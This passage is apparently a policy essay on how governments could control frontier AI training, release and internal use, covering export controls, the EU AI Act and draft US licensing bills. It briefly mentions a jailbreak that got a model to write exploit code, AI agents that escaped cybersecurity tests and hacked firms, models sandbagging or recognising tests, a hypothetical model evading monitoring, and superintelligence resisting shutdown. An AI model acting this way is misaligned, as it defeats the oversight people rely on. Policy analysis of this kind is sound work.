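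It would be harder to do the same with AI. In 1946 the government already owned almost the whole nuclear industry, because it had built it during the war, so the Act mainly stopped a private industry from starting. Today the government would have to take over companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars and compensate their shareholders. AI models would also be harder to control than plutonium, which is scarce and hard to make, because anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in hours. And a single AI model might design both a medicine and a weapon, whereas nuclear electricity and bombs came from different machines.

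The bigger objection is that governments race too. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet nuclear test, the Commission's scientific advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed. President Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead three months later. The American stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to more than 31,000 warheads in 1967. Public ownership had removed the profit motive, but fear of a rival was enough to drive the buildup.

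State projects can also be even harder to challenge than companies. Saunders notes that the government did not tell most of Congress about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Some of the project's scientists petitioned Truman to let Japan consider terms of surrender before he used the bomb, but the petition never reached him, and the project's director looked for evidence that the petition's organiser had broken the law. Engineers at OpenAI who disagree with a decision can at least resign and give interviews.

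The Commission was also flawed because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave licensing to a separate agency. A national AI project would need that separation from the start. If the people building the system also decided whether it was safe, the government would have the same conflict of interest as a company.

People can support public ownership of AI companies, and want a share of the profits, without wanting officials to run the laboratories. In a survey reported in July, 69% supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*), while Blue Rose Research (2026) concluded that voters want the government to protect them and not "to run the industry". The wording of questions also matters. Another Blue Rose question, quoted in Gizmodo's *Americans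 Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, offered a choice between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for tech companies, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Nearly 60% chose help for workers, and given that wording, it's a little surprising that the figure wasn't higher.

A wealth fund is a poor way to control superintelligence. It would spread the gains more fairly, but a government that depended on AI dividends to pay for pensions would have a new reason to approve the next model. Full nationalisation makes more sense as a way to end the race among American companies, and it would need an outside body with the power to refuse approval.

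### A seat, a voice or neither

Yudkowsky and Soares would give companies no share in the decision. Besides the conflict of interest, one argument for excluding them is that influence tends to grow, so a developer that starts by explaining its test results may end up drafting the standard. Saunders adds that people who have spent years building something and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about how it might go wrong, even if they are sincere. But whoever decides would still need facts that only the developers have.

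A developer could instead be a witness. It would have to hand over its test results, incident records and training plans, and its staff would have to answer questions, with penalties for lying or leaving things out. It would have no right to recommend anything, so it would supply the facts without trying to influence the decision. The penalties matter because METR found that Anthropic's public risk report left out examples that made its monitoring look worse.

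The case for letting companies advise as well is that facts usually need interpreting. A regulator that wants to know whether a safeguard would still work on a more capable model needs the judgement of people who have watched safeguards fail, and many of those people work for developers. Companies can also point out when a rule is pointless or easy to evade, as Jared Kaplan did with OpenAI's perplexity limit. His advice was useful, but it also served his employer, which competes with OpenAI. Such advice is much safer if companies give it in public, where rivals and independent scientists can answer it.

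Some institutions go further and give industry a vote. In the International Labour Organization, each country sends four delegates: two from government, one from employers and one from workers. A company with a vote has more reason to share what it knows and to accept a decision it dislikes. Whether one vote among several is harmless depends on the voting rule.

If a five-member board approves projects by majority vote, and each member independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, the board will approve a dangerous project 0.9% of the time. If one seat goes to a developer that always votes yes, only two of the other four members have to be wrong, and the error rate rises to 5.2%. Requiring four votes out of five would lower it to 0.4%, even with the developer on the board. A developer that always votes against halting would likewise raise the chance of wrongly refusing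 a halt, and could veto any halt if the vote had to be unanimous.

A strict enough rule can therefore make a developer's vote tolerable, but it's hard to see what the public gets from that vote that public advice wouldn't provide. It would probably be best to require companies to testify and let them advise in the open, but give them no vote. They would keep full power to stop their own work, and a gatekeeper should never be able to order a frightened developer to continue.

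## Using the powers governments already have

Governments can already overrule a developer without passing a new law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic take its two most capable models offline within hours, and since August the European Commission has been able to order a model off the European market. But both powers apply mainly when a model is released. Neither government has a clear power to stop a training run or to stop a company from using a finished model internally.

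### The June order

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that operate critical infrastructure. The developer can also work with officials to choose these partners, and the public may get the model later than they do.

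The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order isn't aimed at superintelligence. A model that was brilliant at AI research but mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, though in practice the two skills probably go together, since both depend on writing code.

No developer has to take part. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, reads this as ruling out an "FDA for AI", but adds that the government's test could later support a compulsory system. An analysis in Just Security points out that the president couldn't have created such a system by order alone, because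 it would have needed a statute and courts would have quickly blocked an attempt to do without one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary approach leaves gaps if major developers decline to join.

However, section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Commerce used one of those powers, export control, ten days later.

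### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

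The government learned of this and asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that Anthropic refused. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a tool from the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Such letters notify a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. They take effect immediately, without public consultation, and Commerce had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

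Commerce applied the requirement to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. It relied on the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in San Francisco as an export to that person's home country. Even Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

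American customers therefore lost the models because of a practical problem, even though the rule didn't cover them. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to consider controls based on nationality. If developers build such controls, the next letter could leave American users and staff with full access, and the government would have much less power over a release than it seemed to have in June.

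The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Commerce had given no details of its concern, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious reason to play the problem down, but other researchers with the Amazon report could check its claim about the models. The government asked people to trust an assessment it hadn't published.

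Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the department's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). He said other departments hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, evaluates frontier models but can't restrict them, while the bureau can restrict them but isn't mainly an evaluator. A proper gatekeeper would need to be able to do both.

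### What Anthropic could have contested

Anthropic complied, but it had some good legal arguments. The best, which Harvard Law Review examines in *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

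Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to a vast number of questions. But engineers can also work backwards from the version of a program that a computer runs to the code people wrote, and the regulations don't treat sharing that version as a deemed export. In January the House also passed a bill to extend the rules to remote use, which suggests that some members doubted the rules already covered it.

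Anthropic could also have challenged the regulation that Commerce cited, which covers military-intelligence uses and users in a few countries, including Russia and China. Commerce had applied it to foreigners from every country without explaining what military-intelligence use the models served. A second provision that Commerce cited, on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security, fits a frontier model better but doesn't settle whether access is an export. Anthropic might also have tried to claim an exception for widely disseminated software.

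A lawsuit would still have been hard to win, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Harvard Law Review calls the government's legal backing "novel and uncertain", while Rozenshtein finds the framework at least plausible on its face. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June.

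Negotiation ended the dispute. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to future models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

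On 26 June Commerce let a list of American organisations use Mythos again. Its letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also exempted "Anthropic's foreign national employees" from the licence requirement. Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models.

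The government obtained promises about future models that no statute let it demand, without settling whether it had the power it used. Its leverage was impressive but depended on one company's willingness to negotiate instead of fighting.

Commerce would have had more trouble with a developer that published its weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that after publication, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Stopping publication would raise free-speech objections, because courts are hostile to rules that require permission to publish. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Export controls are therefore much stronger against a release that the company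 could reverse by itself than against published weights, which nobody can recall.

### Is this already licensing?

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. OpenAI didn't believe such a process should "become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch.

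The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the two episodes together amount to licensing without a law. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. People with quite different politics agree. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), called the June order a disguised system of compulsory approval. Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, called the result the worst kind of licensing system, arbitrary and imposed after the fact.

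The government can also apply softer pressure. According to an analysis in Lawfare, "voluntary" means something different to a company that sells to the federal government. Kessler told Congress more bluntly that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's route.

The argument against calling this licensing is that no developer has to apply for anything. OpenAI agreed to a request, and Anthropic needed a licence only after it had released its models. Agencies finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other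 governments.

The United States has something closer to a government veto over releases than to licensing, and the veto rests on a threat that may not be legal. OpenAI behaved as if it needed permission, and as long as other developers do the same, they have lost some of their control over release. But a developer with few federal contracts and a good nationality check could release first and argue in court afterwards. A developer that wanted to obey would also have trouble, because it can't look up what it has to prove.

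### Emergency and defence-production powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would let a president restrict more than exports. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and can then block transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest. US sanctions on Russia under the Act already cover some cloud services.

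According to Harvard Law Review, the Act would nevertheless have been an even weaker basis for the Fable order. The Act bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and the existing emergency declaration on information technology concerns imports. The Act is even less likely to cover an American company training a model in Texas with American staff. The Supreme Court held in February 2026 that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs, so it would probably require much clearer wording before finding that the Act gives power over domestic research.

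The Defense Production Act is better suited to finding out about training, because it lets the government collect information from industry. In 2023 President Biden used that power to make developers report their plans for the largest training runs, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, but a president could issue a similar one. Critics objected that Congress had meant the power for studies of the defence industry, not for continuous supervision of a commercial technology.

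The Act also lets the president put defence orders ahead of other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president might therefore try to reserve a datacentre's computers for defence work, leaving too few for a training run. Nobody has tested this, and the Act allows control of the civilian market only for scarce materials that are essential to defence. Its purpose is to get things made, so a president who used it to block a training run would risk a lawsuit. Most of the Act also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

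A president who found no suitable statute could try acting without one, but the precedent is against it. Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back.

### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a statute written for these models. The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Today's frontier models easily pass that threshold.

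The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model directly, using its source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, refuses access or ignores such a demand. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million. That is a large fine, but a company that thought it was about to build superintelligence might be willing to pay it.

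A withdrawal order is harder to ignore, but it applies only to the European market. A developer could comply by leaving that market and keep training in California.

The Commission's first serious test concerns conduct before release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission may open formal investigations of both companies in December, over agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. The AI Office asked the two companies for more information in October. The Chinese outlet Yicai reports in *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) that the agents escaped during cybersecurity tests.

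Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those tests. The companies' best argument is Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. If the agents ran on unreleased models, the wording seems to favour the companies.

The Commission can reply that Article 2 doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent on the public internet is operating outside the laboratory. This argument is clever but a bit strained, because the Act defines such testing as something a developer does deliberately to gather data, and nobody planned for the agents to escape.

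It would do better to rely on the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in Europe. Under Article 55, a provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks from its *development* as well as from its sale and use, and must report serious incidents. If any of the agents ran on a version of a model already on sale, the research exemption may not help the company much. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main pretraining run, although a court could disagree.

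The exemption is more worrying for a model that a company never intends to sell. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that courts use to interpret it, the duties shouldn't apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that built a superintelligence to do its own research could argue that it had no duties to the Commission. The Commission could reply that such a system affects everyone's rights, but it might have to do so after the company had switched the system on.

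The Commission might achieve more through a settlement than through the Act's wording alone. During an inquiry, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. For example, OpenAI or Anthropic could promise stronger sandboxes for all their cybersecurity tests, including tests of unreleased models, to avoid a fine or a withdrawal order. As in the Fable case, the government would use its power over release to bargain for influence over decisions made before release.

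### Training and internal use

The Fable order did apply inside Anthropic, since the company's foreign employees needed a licence to use the models. But its American staff and permanent residents could legally have continued to use both models for research and to train a successor. Commerce might have a stronger legal case if it restricted access to weights, including those of an unfinished model, because giving them to a foreign researcher probably does count as releasing technology. This could seriously slow a training run at a company that depends on foreign talent. Rozenshtein warns that it could also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the danger.

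California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 addresses internal use more directly. It requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state can fine a company that fails to report, but the Act doesn't let it order the company to stop using a model internally.

In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model covered by the Act will cross the compute threshold, which may happen before training ends. That gives officials some warning, but they cannot refuse permission for the run. The table shows what each government can do if a company won't cooperate.

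| Existing power | Starting or continuing training | Internal use | Release | Sharing or securing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | None, though developers may volunteer models still in development | None | None, since early access is voluntary | None |
| US export controls | Can keep foreign staff away from the weights, but can't ban the run | Can exclude foreign staff | Can require a licence for foreign access, though remote use is legally disputed | Strong for transfers abroad, very weak after publication |
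| US emergency economic powers | Doubtful for a domestic run | Doubtful | May block some foreign transactions, but not informational materials | Possible for foreign transactions, with the same exception |
| Defense Production Act | Can probably demand information, and diverting computers is untested | Can probably demand information | No clear power to block | Can probably demand information about security |
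| California's 2025 Act | Can require a published safety framework, but can't stop a run | Can require risk summaries | Can require a published report, but can't block | Can require developers to disclose their security practices |
| EU AI Act | Can require notice and risk assessment for covered models, but can't refuse permission | Largely excluded if purely internal | Can evaluate, restrict, withdraw or recall in the EU, and fine | Can enforce security duties for covered models |

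## Writing a law that requires permission

Neither the US government nor the EU can refuse a developer permission to start a training run, so a law that took this decision away from companies would have to create that power. Members of Congress and AI companies have drafted several laws on frontier AI. None had passed by December 2026 and, judging by their published terms, none would require a developer to get a licence before training. They are still useful to compare because their drafters faced most of the choices a licensing law would involve and made them differently.

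The most detailed text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It provides for outside inspection of the largest developers and would let the Commerce Secretary order emergency stops. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme. They were still pressing for a vote a year later, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that his chamber wouldn't act on AI before the November election, and President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

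Three senior senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were also negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described its terms, but the senators hadn't published a text. By late September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

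One of Senator Mark Warner's two bills went to the Senate Commerce Committee in July. The other would create a safety board with 45 days' access to models. Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on 29 September, but Cruz blocked it by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

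The companies' proposals have no legal force, but they may influence later legislation. OpenAI published a framework in June. A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers leaked in October, and the company has promised to revise it. In November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

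### What triggers the rule

If a law is to cover training, a developer has to be able to tell before training starts whether it needs permission. Computing power is the easiest trigger to use for this. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer can estimate the figure in advance, at roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model that uses a trillion weights and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about

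6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the threshold. The FRONTIER Act also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer couldn't escape by splitting the work into stages.

The computation used to build an AI system is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year. A system that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 4 × 10^25 in three years, well below the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials may raise the threshold but can't lower it. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary may propose a new definition, which takes effect only if Congress enacts it. These limits reassure companies that the rule won't spread to ordinary software, but they're a mistake if superintelligence comes to need less computation, because officials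 couldn't extend the rule on their own to cover it.

The FRONTIER Act also sets financial thresholds. Its inspection duties apply only to developers that have both earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A lighter set of duties applies to developers that reach both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. A laboratory with rich backers that sold nothing until it had built superintelligence would therefore escape both sets of duties, however much it spent. The Commerce Secretary could still order it to stop in an emergency, but might know very little about what it was doing.

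Warner's July bill uses capability instead, covering any model that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety (U.S. Senate, 2026). Capability tracks danger much more closely than compute does. But nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists, so a capability trigger works better for regulating internal use and release than for regulating the start of training. A model that detects a test might also deliberately underperform on it.

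The automation of AI research could also trigger a law. In June, Amodei wanted mandatory testing for this danger, as well as for biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under OpenAI's framework, a stronger CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would measure recursive self-improvement. The biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb recursive self-improvement at all, according to the introduction to Fist's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*.

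This trigger is the closest to what people fear, but it's difficult to define. Engineers already use AI to write most of their code, and a law would have to distinguish that from a model that designs its own successor. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for capabilities research. This avoids part of the problem, because inspectors could check the computer logs without judging how much of the research was automated. They would still have to separate capabilities research from safety research, which often uses the same experiments.

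A law can combine these triggers. Compute could determine who has to apply before training, and capability tests could later determine which models face stricter conditions, including models that turn out to be more dangerous than expected for their size.

### Which decisions need permission

The FRONTIER Act contains a registration requirement that resembles licensing. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers only matters such as the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse one because a project is dangerous. The government would learn who is building frontier models, but developers who file could continue building them.

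The bill does require licences for inspectors. The largest developers would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, which would first check the verifier's methods and its independence from the AI industry. The verifier would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on the internal use of models as well as their release. It could recommend corrections, and the developer would have to reply within 14 days. The bill doesn't clearly oblige the developer to make the corrections, although Commerce could add that duty by regulation.

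The Hawley-Blumenthal bill applies to a company once it takes steps to start a training run. The Energy Department could then demand its code, training data and weights. But the bill prohibits only deployment outside the developer's custody, so a company could use an untested model for its own research indefinitely. The Senate negotiators' draft also focuses on release. A coalition of advocacy groups went further in a September letter to senators, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asking for mandatory, independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

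A law that moved the whole decision from companies to a regulator would need to cover the start of a large training run, the use of the resulting model for AI research, and its release. Three separate applications for every model would be slow, so a single licence could instead set hold points, where the developer must stop for testing and can't resume until the regulator agrees. The regulator would then see evidence from the model itself, which isn't available when it first approves the run.

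### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof affects who decides more than any other part of a licensing law does. A law can forbid a project until the developer shows that it's safe, or permit it until the government shows that it's dangerous. Both rules lead to the same result when the evidence is clear, but when it's unclear, the first keeps the project on hold and the second lets the developer choose whether to go ahead.

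Suppose developers propose 100 projects, of which 10 are dangerous. Tests correctly flag three of the dangerous projects, wrongly clear one and are inconclusive for six. Of the 90 safe projects, the tests clear 40, wrongly flag two as dangerous and are inconclusive for 48.

| Rule | Dangerous projects that go ahead | Safe projects that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Permit unless the government shows danger | 7 of 10 | 88 of 90 |
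| Forbid unless the developer shows safety | 1 of 10 | 40 of 90 |

The tests are equally good in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the 54 unclear cases, which the company decides under the permissive rule. If one dangerous project could kill everyone, seven is a terrible result, though losing 48 harmless projects matters too. For superintelligence, most cases may well be unclear, since METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

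Putting the burden of proof on developers also gives them a reason to pay for better tests, since they can't sell a model until they have good evidence that it's safe. When models are allowed by default, developers have little commercial reason to look for evidence that could get their model blocked.

American regulators have found it hard to carry the burden of proof themselves. In 1989, after ten years of work, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most products containing asbestos, which causes cancer. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, ruling that the agency hadn't justified it well enough. A regulator might also struggle to make the case against an AI model that finished training a month earlier, because it would have had far less time to gather evidence.

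The available bills nevertheless put the burden of proof on the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary must find that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" and show at a hearing that adequate evidence supports the order. Anthropic's draft is stricter, as the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

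Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That seems right as a comparison of the texts, but Anthropic has a decent argument for involving a judge. In June the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw two models without explaining its concern in any detail, and a government that can refuse permission without giving evidence could use that power against a company it dislikes. But a court could also protect companies by reviewing refusals, without the government having to prove danger first.

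The word "imminent" causes another problem. The FRONTIER Act defines it as present or impending, so a developer could argue that a model six months from completion threatens nobody yet. By the time the danger was undeniably imminent, a superintelligence might already be able to resist a shutdown. The bill gives Commerce power over development, but officials may struggle to use it early enough.

A law also has to specify how much risk is acceptable. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. This test sets no upper limit on risk, so someone who expected superintelligence to cure every disease could approve a 10% chance of extinction. A numerical limit, such as a 1% chance over the life of the project, would be much clearer, but it may not currently be possible to show that a superintelligence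 meets it. A licensing law with a strict standard could therefore amount to a ban until safety research improves. People who prefer licensing to a ban need to decide beforehand whether they would accept that.

### When the regulator doesn't answer

In 1960 an American company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration hadn't objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept finding it incomplete, and each time the 60-day period restarted. Meanwhile, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company needs the agency's approval before it can sell a new drug.

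Most of the AI proposals resemble the older drug law. Warner's July bill would make developers give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. Amodei's waiting period would be longer but would also end automatically. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in testing, but it sets no deadline for the results and doesn't require developers to wait for them. If the Energy Department were slow to produce results, a company could reasonably argue that it had cooperated and was free to release its model.

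Delays are likely. Suppose a regulator has three teams that each need two months to examine a model, so they can examine 18 models a year. If developers submit 30, the regulator won't get to 12 of them that year. The law could let developers go ahead with those 12 by default or make them wait for approval. Making them wait is safer, but it also gives a hostile government an easy way to stop AI development without admitting it, by refusing to hire examiners.

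The law should probably treat an application as refused if the regulator doesn't answer it, and let the applicant go to court after a fixed period. The court could order the regulator to decide, but not to approve. Congress would also need to fund enough staff before the duty to apply began. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar gap in OpenAI's June framework, whose list of obligations is really a sequence with "unstated prerequisites". For example, a developer can't pass a government evaluation until the government knows how to run it.

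### Stopping, appealing and punishing

Even a good licensing system will sometimes approve a project that turns out to be dangerous, so someone needs the power to stop it quickly. The FRONTIER Act would give that power to the Commerce Secretary. A verifier that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending training, internal use or release. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it, and the Secretary could skip advance notice if the danger left no time for it. The Secretary would have to consult the department's AI security official but could act without that official's agreement.

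That is fast enough for many emergencies, but it makes one political appointee responsible for every stop. A Secretary who wanted American companies to win the AI race might never issue an order. Section 8 would also be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Commerce tried to use an export-control order for that purpose again, the developer could have a court declare it unenforceable. This protects companies from improvised legal theories, but it removes the president's other options if the Secretary won't act.

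Anthropic's draft requires the government to go to court before it can block a model. The Senate negotiators' draft would let the government block a release first, and the company would then have to sue. Even if the same judge heard the same evidence, the model would stay available during the lawsuit under Anthropic's draft but stay blocked under the negotiators' draft. If the company planned to publish the model's weights, even a few days' delay in court could make the government's eventual victory worthless.

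The FRONTIER Act limits appeals for this reason. Courts could suspend a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, but the order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

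Only developers can bring these appeals. Anyone drafting a full licensing law should also consider whether people can challenge an approval. American nuclear law lets people request a hearing if a reactor licence may affect their interests, and the same rule for superintelligence would include everyone. Letting eight billion people appeal would be absurd, but a public advocate could appeal on their behalf. If nobody could challenge approvals, the regulator would be sued only when it refused permission, and would gradually become more inclined to grant it.

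An order should also cover whatever a suspended model has helped to build. The FRONTIER Act extends a stop to modified copies and to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. That is useful, but it may not cover some forms of recursive self-improvement. If the model invented a better training method and engineers used that method to train a successor on other data, the successor might not count as a derived model.

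The proposed fines vary widely. Warner's July bill sets a minimum of $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, which is about 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets it at $1 million a day. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defied an emergency order could owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. Prison is a much better deterrent than a fine for an executive who expects superintelligence to make the company very rich. The order would also bind outsiders who knowingly helped to break it, presumably including a cloud provider that kept the training run going.

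### One model under two bills

Imagine that a company has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI in the past three years. On 1 March it starts training a new model, Heron, with 5 × 10^26 operations. In June, Heron evades its monitoring in a few tests. Afterwards it behaves perfectly, and nobody knows whether the engineers fixed the problem or Heron learned to recognise the tests. The company wants to use Heron for AI research from July and release it in October. The table assumes that each bill is in force and its inspectors are ready.

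| Step | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts in March | The Energy Department can demand code, data and weights, but can't stop the run | The company must have registered, published a safety framework and hired a verifier, but nobody approves the run |
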